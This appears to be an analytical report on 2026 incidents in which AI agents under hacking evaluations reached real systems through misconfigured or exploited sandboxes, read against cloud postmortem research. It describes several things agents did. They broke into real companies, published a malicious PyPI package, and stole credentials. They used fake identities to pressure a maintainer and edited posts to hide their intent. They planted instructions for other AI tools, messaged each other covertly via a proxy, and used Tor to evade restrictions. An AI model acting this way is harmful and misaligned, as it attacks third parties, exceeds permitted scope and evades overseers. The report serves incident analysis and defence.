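# Why AI agent test environments are repeatedly misconfigured, and what cloud outage postmortems show about it

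## Test sandboxes, configuration errors and postmortems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Developers and outside evaluators test agents before release, and they run hacking tests in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines that should keep the agent from affecting anything outside. In July and August 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents under test had acted against real outside systems, in some cases because a network path that the testers believed was closed was open. A wrong setting like this is called a misconfiguration. Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, have long published accounts, called postmortems, of failures that began with a misconfiguration. These are probably the closest thing to a track record for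 this kind of mistake.

Such failures could come from habits that testers can fix, from the complexity of the systems, or from the agents themselves. On the first view, testers skipped checks that competent operators already know how to make. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) leans toward this view, placing its own cases closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the agent) than to a failure of the model's alignment. On the second view, systems with many interacting parts keep failing in new ways whatever checks their owners adopt. On the third, the settings are much as they always were, and the main change is that agents now find and use openings that earlier models would have missed. These views can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If skipped checks are the main cause,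 a plain connection test before each run should prevent most of these failures. If complexity is the main cause, open paths should keep turning up where nobody thought to test. If the agents are the main cause, settings that did no harm for years should start doing harm as models improve.

### How an agent test works

A test has a model, tools, a sandbox, a task and a score. The model produces text, and a program called the harness turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a typical arrangement in which each run got its own container, a lightweight isolated computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately, so the network settings could be wrong even if the container was sound.

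Cutting the container off completely would break many tasks, because programs depend on code packages that other people publish online. OpenAI used a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores outside software so that test machines don't have to contact the internet themselves. Depending on the workload, some runs were meant to have no internet and no tools, while others got limited browsing through a cache.

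Most of the hacking tests at issue are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for several AI developers, gives the model a goal, details of the environment, instructions for the tools and a limited number of interactions. The flag is a string nobody could guess, usually random characters. A run succeeds if the flag appears anywhere in the agent's commands, their output or the model's own text. This makes scoring objective and easy, but an agent that finds the flag by attacking a machine outside the exercise does as well under this rule alone as one that solves the puzzle as intended.

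Only the task's scope, meaning the targets and actions the test permits, rules out such a route, and the testers have to state that scope. In the runs that went wrong, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access but had not limited where it could look for the flag. Realistic detail would not have revealed that a target was real either, since test networks often include such detail on purpose.

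The volume of testing makes problems harder to spot. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours, and that the trouble it found usually came late in a run, often hundreds of turns in. The logs are full of attacks because the tests are designed to elicit them, so an alarm triggered by suspicious behaviour would go off constantly.

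### Why testers remove safeguards and open the network

Released models come with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous uses. Security testers switch these off to learn what the underlying model could do for an attacker who got past them, partly so that they can design better filters. Anthropic calls this practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI (2026) gives the same reason for doing it. The models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training, whereas OpenAI ran its models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests.

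In tests without the release safeguards, the sandbox alone has to provide the protection that several layers provide together in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is safe only if containment holds, and that the safeguards would have blocked what its agents did.

Testers give agents internet access for a similar reason. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute deliberately gave its agents open access for this reason and to let them download tools. Irregular also argues that threat scenarios are less realistic without controlled access. TNW (2026), a technology news site, points out that Irregular has a stake in the argument because of its own misconfigurations, and that opening sandboxes would reverse a generation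 of practice in malware research.

The measurement argument seems right, but it doesn't justify full internet access. An agent that needs to download a tool needs a route to that tool, and hardly needs to open accounts on public websites or write to strangers. Since its incident, AISI has started building finer network controls into its simulated networks. It now wants a justification for each grant of internet access, which used to be the default.

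### Misconfiguration, software flaws and unwise settings

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *misconfiguration* broadly. Its glossary entry includes any "incorrect or suboptimal configuration" that may lead to vulnerabilities, and, in another definition, a setting that violates a configuration policy or permits unintended behaviour affecting security. NIST generally counts misconfigurations as a kind of vulnerability, though one of its testing programmes uses "vulnerability" only for software flaws.

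A narrower definition than NIST's is more useful for sorting the AI incidents. NIST's definition includes the word "suboptimal", which also covers settings that somebody chose knowingly and that later turned out badly. In the narrower sense, a misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what its owners intended or believed, while the software itself works as built. A software vulnerability is an error in the program's design or code, which can exist even when the settings are exactly right.

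In *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2010) describe a category that helps with that last group. Besides software flaws and security settings, they recognise feature misuse, in which a useful feature relies on a trust assumption that someone can violate. A setting that alters only security counts as a configuration issue, while one that turns a whole feature on or off falls under misuse. Internet access for an agent looks much more like a whole feature. Scarfone and Mell also observe that trust assumptions can become outdated. Their example is a protocol for matching addresses on local networks, which accepts every reply as true. Engineers standardised it more than 25 years before they wrote, and threats had changed so much that its assumptions were unlikely to still be reasonable.

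Owners also can't avoid the problem by choosing the strictest value for every setting. Scarfone and Mell consider a rule that locks an account after one wrong password. It gives the best protection against guessing, but it also locks out anyone who mistypes once and lets an attacker lock out legitimate users at will.

### Three ways a path can be open

A firewall is a program that decides which network traffic may pass. Many firewalls check a list of rules in order and apply the first one that matches. Some invented rules show the different ways an agent can end up with access to the network outside its sandbox.

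```
allow  sandbox -> anywhere    # temporary, for setup
deny   sandbox -> anywhere
```

An engineer added the top line on the first day to install software, then forgot about it. It matches all traffic, so the line below never takes effect. The firewall works as built, but the team has documented the sandbox as sealed and told the agent in its prompt that it has no internet access. This is **a path left open by mistake**, a misconfiguration in the narrow sense, and Anthropic's incidents are of this kind.

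```
allow  sandbox -> anywhere    # agents need to download tools
```

Here the team wrote the line on purpose and knows it is there. At the time, the models could do little with an open connection except fetch things. Later models can do much more, so this is now **a path opened on purpose whose risk nobody reviewed again**. Comparing the setting with what the team intended would not reveal a fault, because the two match. AISI describes its own case almost exactly this way, saying it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

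```
allow  sandbox -> package proxy
deny   sandbox -> anywhere
```

These rules are correct and in the right order. However, the proxy must itself reach the internet to fetch packages, and it has an undiscovered flaw. The agent finds the flaw and uses it to make the proxy forward its traffic. The firewall rules allow this because the agent connects only to the proxy. This is **a permitted path that the agent exploited**. OpenAI reports that its models got out this way, through a vulnerability in the proxy that even the vendor hadn't known about.

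Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between access by misconfiguration and access that a tester granted deliberately. In practice the distinction can be unclear. Anthropic traces the open path in its tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and when one organisation builds an environment and another runs its model there, the two may have intended different things. A single incident can also involve more than one kind of fault, so the classes are better suited to sorting individual paths than whole incidents. AISI, for example, had opened its network on purpose, but in a number of runs it had also misconfigured the task prompt, so that the task wrongly appeared to have no solution within its scope.

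The forgotten setup line is a latent error, a fault that goes unnoticed until some event makes it matter. If an agent never tries the connection, it completes its task and gets its score, and nothing looks wrong. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April 2026, but neither the company nor its partner knew the connection was open until a review of past runs in late July.

### What a postmortem contains

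Google's handbook for site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, has shaped the way much of the industry writes about failure. Its chapter *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken to limit it, its root causes and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. Teams typically write one after events such as downtime that users notice, any loss of data, or a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person happened to notice the problem. Senior engineers then check that the draft is complete and that its analysis of causes is deep enough.

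A second Google book, in a chapter of the same title, describes a case in which engineers were retiring a rack of servers. The automation failed partway, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and a latent bug in the code made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Google uses the case to distinguish good planned repairs from bad ones. A good one has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify, such as an alert when more than a given share of machines goes out of service. Google's example of a bad one is to "make humans less error-prone". A similar incident happened three years later, but by Google's account the earlier repairs had greatly reduced its reach.

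Google also wants postmortems to be blameless. The writers identify what contributed to the failure without blaming any person or team, and they assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. In Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, the engineer John Allspaw defends this approach on practical grounds. Engineers who expect punishment leave out what they did, saw and assumed. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, latent conditions stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Allspaw still holds engineers accountable. He thinks the one who made the mistake knows it best and should help design the repair.

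Allspaw (2024) has since grown wary of the label "blameless", remarking that the more people in a company say their reviews are blameless, the less likely it is to be true.

The blameless convention fits AI incidents a little awkwardly. Google reasons that an organisation can't "fix" people but can fix systems and processes. An agent's developer, however, can retrain the agent. Anthropic invokes blameless postmortem culture and plans its repairs as if it alone were responsible, yet it also finds that one model's conduct fell short and needs more training. Investigators who follow the convention strictly look for gaps in process, so they will tend to favour the practices view before weighing the evidence about the agent.

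### How far to trust a provider's own account

Published postmortems differ from internal ones. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021) argues that the core purpose of a public post is to restore confidence. Companies choose which incidents to write about, usually the severe or conspicuous ones, and public relations or legal staff often write or edit the posts. Posts rarely link to earlier incidents, since admitting to a repeat would undercut the reassurance. This makes it especially hard to tell from public posts whether failures recur.

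Irregular's account of its own part in the 2026 incidents committed the company to very little. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the company gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also noted the lack of dates and named owners for the repairs, and concluded that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". AISI, by contrast, named the models, counted the actions, gave detection times and committed to an independent review.

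Even so, these accounts are essential, because outsiders mostly do not have the provider's logs. They deserve most trust where they are specific and where they embarrass the writer. AISI's admission that it was slow to revisit a decision is much better evidence than an assurance that everything is now fixed. Accounts can also become more complete over time. OpenAI's first post, on 21 July 2026, described a break-out that its security team had discovered. Its later technical report added that an alert on 27 June had already led responders to agents misusing the package proxy in the same kind of evaluation, and that on-call staff had advised that the run need not be stopped.

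## What failed in the AI testing incidents of 2026

Most of these incidents became public within about two weeks, largely because one disclosure prompted the search that led to the next. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It found three, all in environments that Irregular had built, and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website from the same testing environment. OpenAI's disclosure therefore seems to have led indirectly to the discovery of another incident involving its models. AISI discovered its case separately, when its security staff noticed odd network traffic on 28 July.

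The number of known cases therefore depends a good deal on who looked and how hard. The incidents go back at least to January.

### Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environments

Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, at first with 40 capture-the-flag tasks and later also with environments from outside partners. Most of these environments have no internet connection, and the prompt tells the model so. In the tests that went wrong, the prompt said this too, but a path to the internet had been left open by mistake. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions, which suggests that nobody had written these down in a form both sides could check.

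Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which they thought the company's model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. They stopped all hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of the review, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the logs for about three months before anyone searched for it.

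In the most damaging of the three incidents, Irregular had invented a company for a scenario about a malicious employee who tries to reach sensitive data in a production database. The instructions gave the company's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it, but the name also matched a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported in a longer assessment that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post did not mention any deletion.

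Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this obscure domain. The company also notes that people constantly register new domains, so a name that was available when an engineer wrote the scenario may be registered later.

The main fault was probably the open network, not the name clash, which attracted a lot of attention. If the network had been closed, an agent looking for the real domain would have found nothing. Agents with open network access also did harm in scenarios where no invented company shared its name with a real one.

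In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's new developers to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers use. The package did not exist. The model opened a PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name. It stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, previously unknown to the model, that automatically scans new packages for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the security company's systems.

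The other incident involved an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses on the real internet, broke into one company's application by well-known methods, and stopped once it concluded that the application was real. (How the three models interpreted such signs, and why two of them carried on, bears mainly on the view that agents are the cause.)

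Hardly anyone noticed the incidents as they happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's automated security removed the malicious package, but Anthropic had to tell the registry where it had come from. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live would have had plenty of time to step in.

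### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its July search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into third parties' systems. No one at the company knew about the incident until about seven months after it happened.

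Anthropic attributes the gap to the volume of material and its wish to disclose quickly, which led it to rely on an AI agent for the search. The company had chosen the 141,006 runs because it believed that those were the ones in which Claude could have reached the internet, but there were others. This may be a more basic problem, because the first attempt to measure the damage seems to have repeated, on a smaller scale, the original mistake of being wrong about which test machines were online.

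The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking, training records, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for traces of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude then read the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

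This second search is more trustworthy than the first because it started from traces of actual connections rather than anyone's memory of how a test was set up. It still relied on a model to judge the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic reports elsewhere in the assessment that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's newer monitors not to raise an alarm. The search did catch the Mythos 5 incident, which is somewhat reassuring. The phrase "no others of similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases.

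Anthropic's total is now four incidents in seven runs, with four different models, all in environments from the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause was not "a model deciding to break out". That is right about how the connection came to exist, but it leaves open how much blame the models deserve for what they did with it. Anthropic judged them more harshly in the assessment than it had in July.

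### One cause or several

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about the extent of the problem. Irregular writes that it "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that all later disclosures concern the issue that one customer made public on 30 July. That customer, Anthropic, writes that each of the three incidents in its post involved a different fictional scenario.

In a post of 4 August on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) describes a capture-the-flag task in Irregular's environment. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. The scenario is almost certainly the same as in the Opus 4.7 incident, given how closely the details match. Irregular confirms that models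 from a few of its customers targeted the same domain.

(The date of OpenAI's case is uncertain. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* puts the incident itself on 29 July, but OpenAI gives that as the day on which Irregular notified it. The run must have happened earlier, and OpenAI does not say when.)

So Irregular's claim holds for OpenAI's disclosure but not for everything in Anthropic's. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 addresses belong to scenarios with different plots, models and victims, and a name clash explains neither. Irregular also claims less in the body of its post than in the summary. In the body, it says that it will mainly discuss the first of Anthropic's incidents, and that "most of the issues" (plural) it discovered came down to controls on internet access.

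The public accounts don't show whether one faulty template was reused across scenarios or each scenario was misconfigured separately. Anthropic refers to a single misunderstanding behind its first three incidents, but also to a misconfiguration "in each case". A shared fault seems more likely, because the same supplier's environments had the same problem from January onwards while its customers kept telling their models otherwise. That would make it a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or affects several organisations at once.

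If one fault at one supplier caused all five incidents at the two developers, they would be much weaker evidence than they seem that many teams make this mistake independently. They would be better evidence that a supplier's mistake affects every customer who relies on its description of the network without checking it.

Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures from July, six runs in 141,006, work out to about 1 in 23,500. Both rates measure how often an agent attacked an outsider, not how often the connection was open. Irregular says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, as one would expect when the intended target is reachable. A sandbox could therefore have been open in every run and still have produced a very low rate of incidents. Neither company has given the share of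 runs with an open connection, which one would need to judge how carefully the testers configured their networks.

### AISI's open network

AISI had deliberately opened the network for tests that compared an older simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models on the two networks 122 times in total, starting on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own break-out. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break through this barrier.

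The agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and listed several systems that were not, but it did not explain what the agents were allowed to do with their internet access. Anthropic thinks that in its own cases, the models would probably never have gone online if the prompt had set out the scope clearly. AISI's prompt came much closer to doing that, and some agents still went out of bounds.

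In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. This implies that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is far higher than Irregular's 1 in 10,000, but the two are not really comparable, since AISI's agents knew that they were online and the task was very hard. The runs also weren't fully independent. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions in public places where later agents found and reused them. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the low rate as a property of the models. It may mostly reflect how seldom agents in the other tests had a reason to look outside the test environment.

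In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, some containing harmful code, and planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. The maintainer rejected the change, and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only inside an isolated machine. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on individual people being vigilant.

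GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were smaller. In the first, OpenAI reports, the model reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the second, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet and loaded it with attack code meant for the simulated network. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

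AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and it detected the agent's unsanctioned behaviour partly by luck. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions at GitHub. Ordinary web traffic would have looked much more like an agent downloading tools, which was the reason the machine had an internet connection. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the unsanctioned behaviour had gone on for up to three days.

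The network was configured as AISI intended, so the only known misconfiguration was in the task prompts of some runs. AISI doubts that those prompts fully explain the agent's behavior, because in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the test environment.

The decision about the network is harder to excuse because AISI, by its own account, already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It made an exception for tests in which it asked capable models to behave like attackers, with the developers' filters switched off.

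### The package proxy at OpenAI

OpenAI's case is the most complicated of the group and the best documented, with a table of events timed to the minute. Its basic barrier against direct internet access seems to have worked, since OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect on 9 July. The agents got out through the package proxy, which was OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog.

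The trouble began with a shared password. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential so that they could fetch packages, but it also let them store files on the proxy. The first known file dates from 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the proxy asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but they could now exchange messages without exploiting any software vulnerability. Scarfone and Mell's category of feature misuse fits this quite well, because the proxy worked as designed, but the design relied on the assumption that nobody with permission to store files would use them to communicate.

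By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the proxy. Around the same time an internal team noticed the message board and some disallowed internet access. However, OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the next stage, in early July, did not know that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant.

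On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used a different route, the web cache that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face. Agents were therefore writing to Hugging Face's platform more than six weeks before agents broke into its servers, though OpenAI has found no link between the two events.

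On 26 June, agents in a run of ExploitGym, a hacking test, used another flaw in the proxy to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. The next day, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the internal network, and responders traced it to the test. They understood that agents were leaving messages on the proxy and using it to reach other machines, but on-call staff judged the alert not serious enough to stop the run. The responders seem to have had nearly all the information they needed to recognize the problem as serious. The one missing fact may have been that a different team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier.

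An outage finally prompted OpenAI to act. The agents put so much traffic through the proxy that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. If the agents had used the proxy less, they might well have kept their access longer.

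Engineers had a rebuilt proxy running early on 6 July. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known vulnerable routes, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new proxy failed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website again. Later that day they had a new message board, this time writing their notes in folder names.

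The second way out relied on a separate, unknown flaw that nobody could have blocked in advance. But after repairing particular weaknesses in the proxy, the responders left it connected to both the internet and agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to find new flaws. Someone listing the machines that could pass traffic to the outside, however securely, would have put the proxy first.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used exposed credentials and new vulnerabilities to get into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for answers to their test. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

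Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected, not yet knowing that its own agents were the intruders. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity around the proxy shortly after noon on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face recognised some that it had already replaced. In the first hours of the clean-up, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

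This case belongs mainly to the class in which agents exploited permitted paths. But several of the weaknesses were ordinary, so the episode was more preventable than descriptions that mention only the previously unknown vulnerabilities suggest. Many workloads shared one credential. On 19 July, agents took over an underlying machine through an operating-system flaw that was already public. The same day, agents from a different internal model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the proxy's storage that anyone could read without logging in.

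### A setup error inside the simulation

In a later AISI test, a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than the institute intended, but nothing got out of the test environment. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes the test, which used the institute's hardest simulated company network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

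This was a misconfiguration in the narrow sense and it affected the measurement, but it was not an escape and fits none of the three classes of open path. The agents received access that a real attacker might have had to gain first, which makes the result a little harder to interpret. Still, that head start alone would hardly explain why they succeeded in every completed run against a network with no planted weakness.

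The error also bears on how easily testers can get rid of such mistakes. After its July incident, AISI said it was adding checks that tasks were correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Either those checks were not yet in place for this test or they didn't cover an agent's starting permissions. AISI had just been through a public incident and was presumably being careful, but it still made a setup mistake. This gives some support to the complexity view, although it is only one case and the harm was slight.

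### The cases compared

In the table below, time to detection runs from the first known access to outside systems until someone in a testing organisation recognised it. OpenAI's proxy has two rows because agents left by different routes before and after the rebuild, and detection also differed.

| Case | Class | Who was wrong about what | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents, in Irregular's environments | Path left open by mistake | Anthropic and Irregular both thought the machines were offline | About three months for the earliest (April to late July) | Anthropic, searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
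| Anthropic's fourth incident, also in Irregular's environment | Path left open by mistake | The same, and Anthropic's first search also missed runs that had been online | About seven months (January to August) | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | Path left open by mistake | The prompt told the models they were offline, and Irregular thought the target's name was fictional | Unknown, as OpenAI gives no date for the run | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
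| AISI's July tests | Path opened on purpose whose risk nobody reviewed again, plus misconfigured prompts | AISI thought an old judgement about risk still held for newer models | Up to three days (25 to 28 July) | AISI's general security monitoring |
| OpenAI's package proxy before the rebuild | Permitted path that agents exploited, helped by a shared credential | OpenAI thought the proxy gave agents packages and nothing more; on-call staff thought the run could safely continue | Around the same day for one team (26 May), but 40 days until the shutdown on 5 July | An internal team in May, a monitoring tool in June, and responders to an outage in July |
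| OpenAI's package proxy after the rebuild, including the Hugging Face intrusion | Permitted path that agents exploited | OpenAI thought that closing the known routes made it safe to restart | About eleven and a half days (8 to 19 July) | Hugging Face first, on its own systems, then OpenAI's monitoring |
| AISI's hardest simulated network, reported in December | None, since no agent got out | AISI gave agents more starting access than it intended | No outside access; AISI disclosed the error with its results | AISI |

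## The case that known practices would have prevented the incidents

The practices view holds that the incidents happened because testers left out precautions that competent operators already knew how to take. Two of the organisations involved have said something close to this about themselves. Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and it ended its July post with "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, along with more alignment work, could overcome this type of risk. Irregular wrote that "better implementation of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind", but added that this may stop being true as models get stronger.

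Outside experts were blunter. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, calls the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and rejects the idea of an "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Robert Costello of Merlin Group would expect leading AI companies to set the standard for systems that assume people will make mistakes.

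In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar (2026) argues that the same controls stop human attackers and AI agents because both use the same techniques. Much of the argument concerns weaknesses in the victims' defences, such as weak passwords and an exposed debug page. Better passwords would have limited the damage but would not have closed the open connection.

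Most of these people have some interest in the conclusion. Nahum, Varadarajan and McKerchar work for companies that sell security, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to blame the network rather than the model. But Anthropic later assessed its models more harshly and still traced the connection itself to a misconfiguration. Irregular probably had the least to gain, since it built the environments, but saying that existing safeguards would mostly have been enough also reassures its customers.

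### The argument and the missing checks

Put as an argument, the view comes to this:

1. The errors behind the incidents were ordinary ones.
2. Checks that catch such errors already existed.
3. The checks were cheap compared with the tests they would have protected.
4. The testers left them out.
5. So most of the incidents would not have happened if the testers had followed known practice.

The errors look ordinary, and a bank auditor would probably recognise all three: an open connection that everyone thought was closed, a credential shared among many workloads, and an outdated decision about risk.

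The organisations have also named most of the missing checks themselves:

- Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path before the tests began, live monitoring of the logs, and more thorough reading of transcripts or network logs, both by its own staff and by Irregular's. It thinks these could have prevented the incidents or at least made them less likely.
- Irregular, besides wanting clearer agreements with customers, says it needs a more systematic way to review each test again before every run. It is also expanding manual review and creating an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment.
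- AISI names its slowness to revisit the decision on internet access and its lack of monitoring designed for the test.
- OpenAI concedes that one team's knowledge of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who dealt with the proxy.

The check on internet paths was certainly cheap. Trying to reach a few public websites from inside a sandbox takes seconds, while the runs that went wrong in Irregular's environments went on for many hours. Live monitoring costs more, because somebody has to judge the constant alarms that a hacking test sets off. An alarm that goes off only when a supposedly sealed sandbox connects to a public address would avoid most of that work. (AISI could not have used such an alarm, because it had opened its network on purpose.)

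The conclusion that known practices would have prevented the incidents also depends on somebody acting on what a check finds. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, and the missing practice in that case was a rule about when to stop.

### Configuration errors in other systems

More than twenty years of research counting configuration errors supports the claim that they are ordinary. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examined the failure records of three large, unnamed internet services. The records covered more than 500 failures of single components and more than a hundred failures that users could notice. For each failure that users could notice, the researchers looked for the first component that had failed, counting the human operator as a component.

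Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services. At all three, more than half of the operator errors that led to a service failure were configuration errors. Operators made most of these while changing the system during normal maintenance. Spare machines did little to contain the errors, because operators tend to work on files that affect the whole service or a large part of it.

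The researchers then examined which precautions could have helped with 40 failures at one service, a web portal. More testing of the live system, with the settings it actually used, would have mitigated 26 of them, far more than any other precaution. The portal's operators already did some of this testing, so they knew about the practice but didn't do enough of it.

This is probably the figure in the literature most favourable to the view that known practices would have prevented the incidents. But Oppenheimer and colleagues left out security incidents because the three services recorded them inconsistently, so their data can't show how often an operator leaves a path open without breaking anything.

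Newer work suggests that configuration errors persist. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) ranks them first among the causes that Microsoft and Google gave for their own cloud outages. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents from Microsoft's AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. They classified the severe ones by hand and attributed 24.5 percent to configuration issues, slightly less than to infrastructure faults but more than to code bugs.

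Chen and colleagues also found that people, not automated monitors, detected 38.3 percent of the incidents in AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other cloud services. They note that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. This fits the practices view quite well, because the company knew how to monitor cloud services and mostly did, but monitored its newest ones less effectively. However, these incidents were outages and bad outputs at one company, not escapes from a sandbox.

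*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) covers errors closer to those in the AI incidents. Kubernetes is software for running containers across many machines, and the study sorted 2,613 posts about it from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Access and privileges made up the largest category, at 23.8 percent, and image and network security made up another 19 percent. These shares may not match how often each error occurs, because people rarely ask about settings they believe are correct.

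### How much a simple check catches

Whether a check catches an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, studied 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers and 237 from four widely used open-source systems. Most were mistakes in setting a parameter, a named value such as a time limit or a file path. Depending on the system, between 38.1 and 53.7 percent of these mistakes clearly broke a rule about format or permitted values, so an automatic checker could have flagged them without knowing what the operator wanted.

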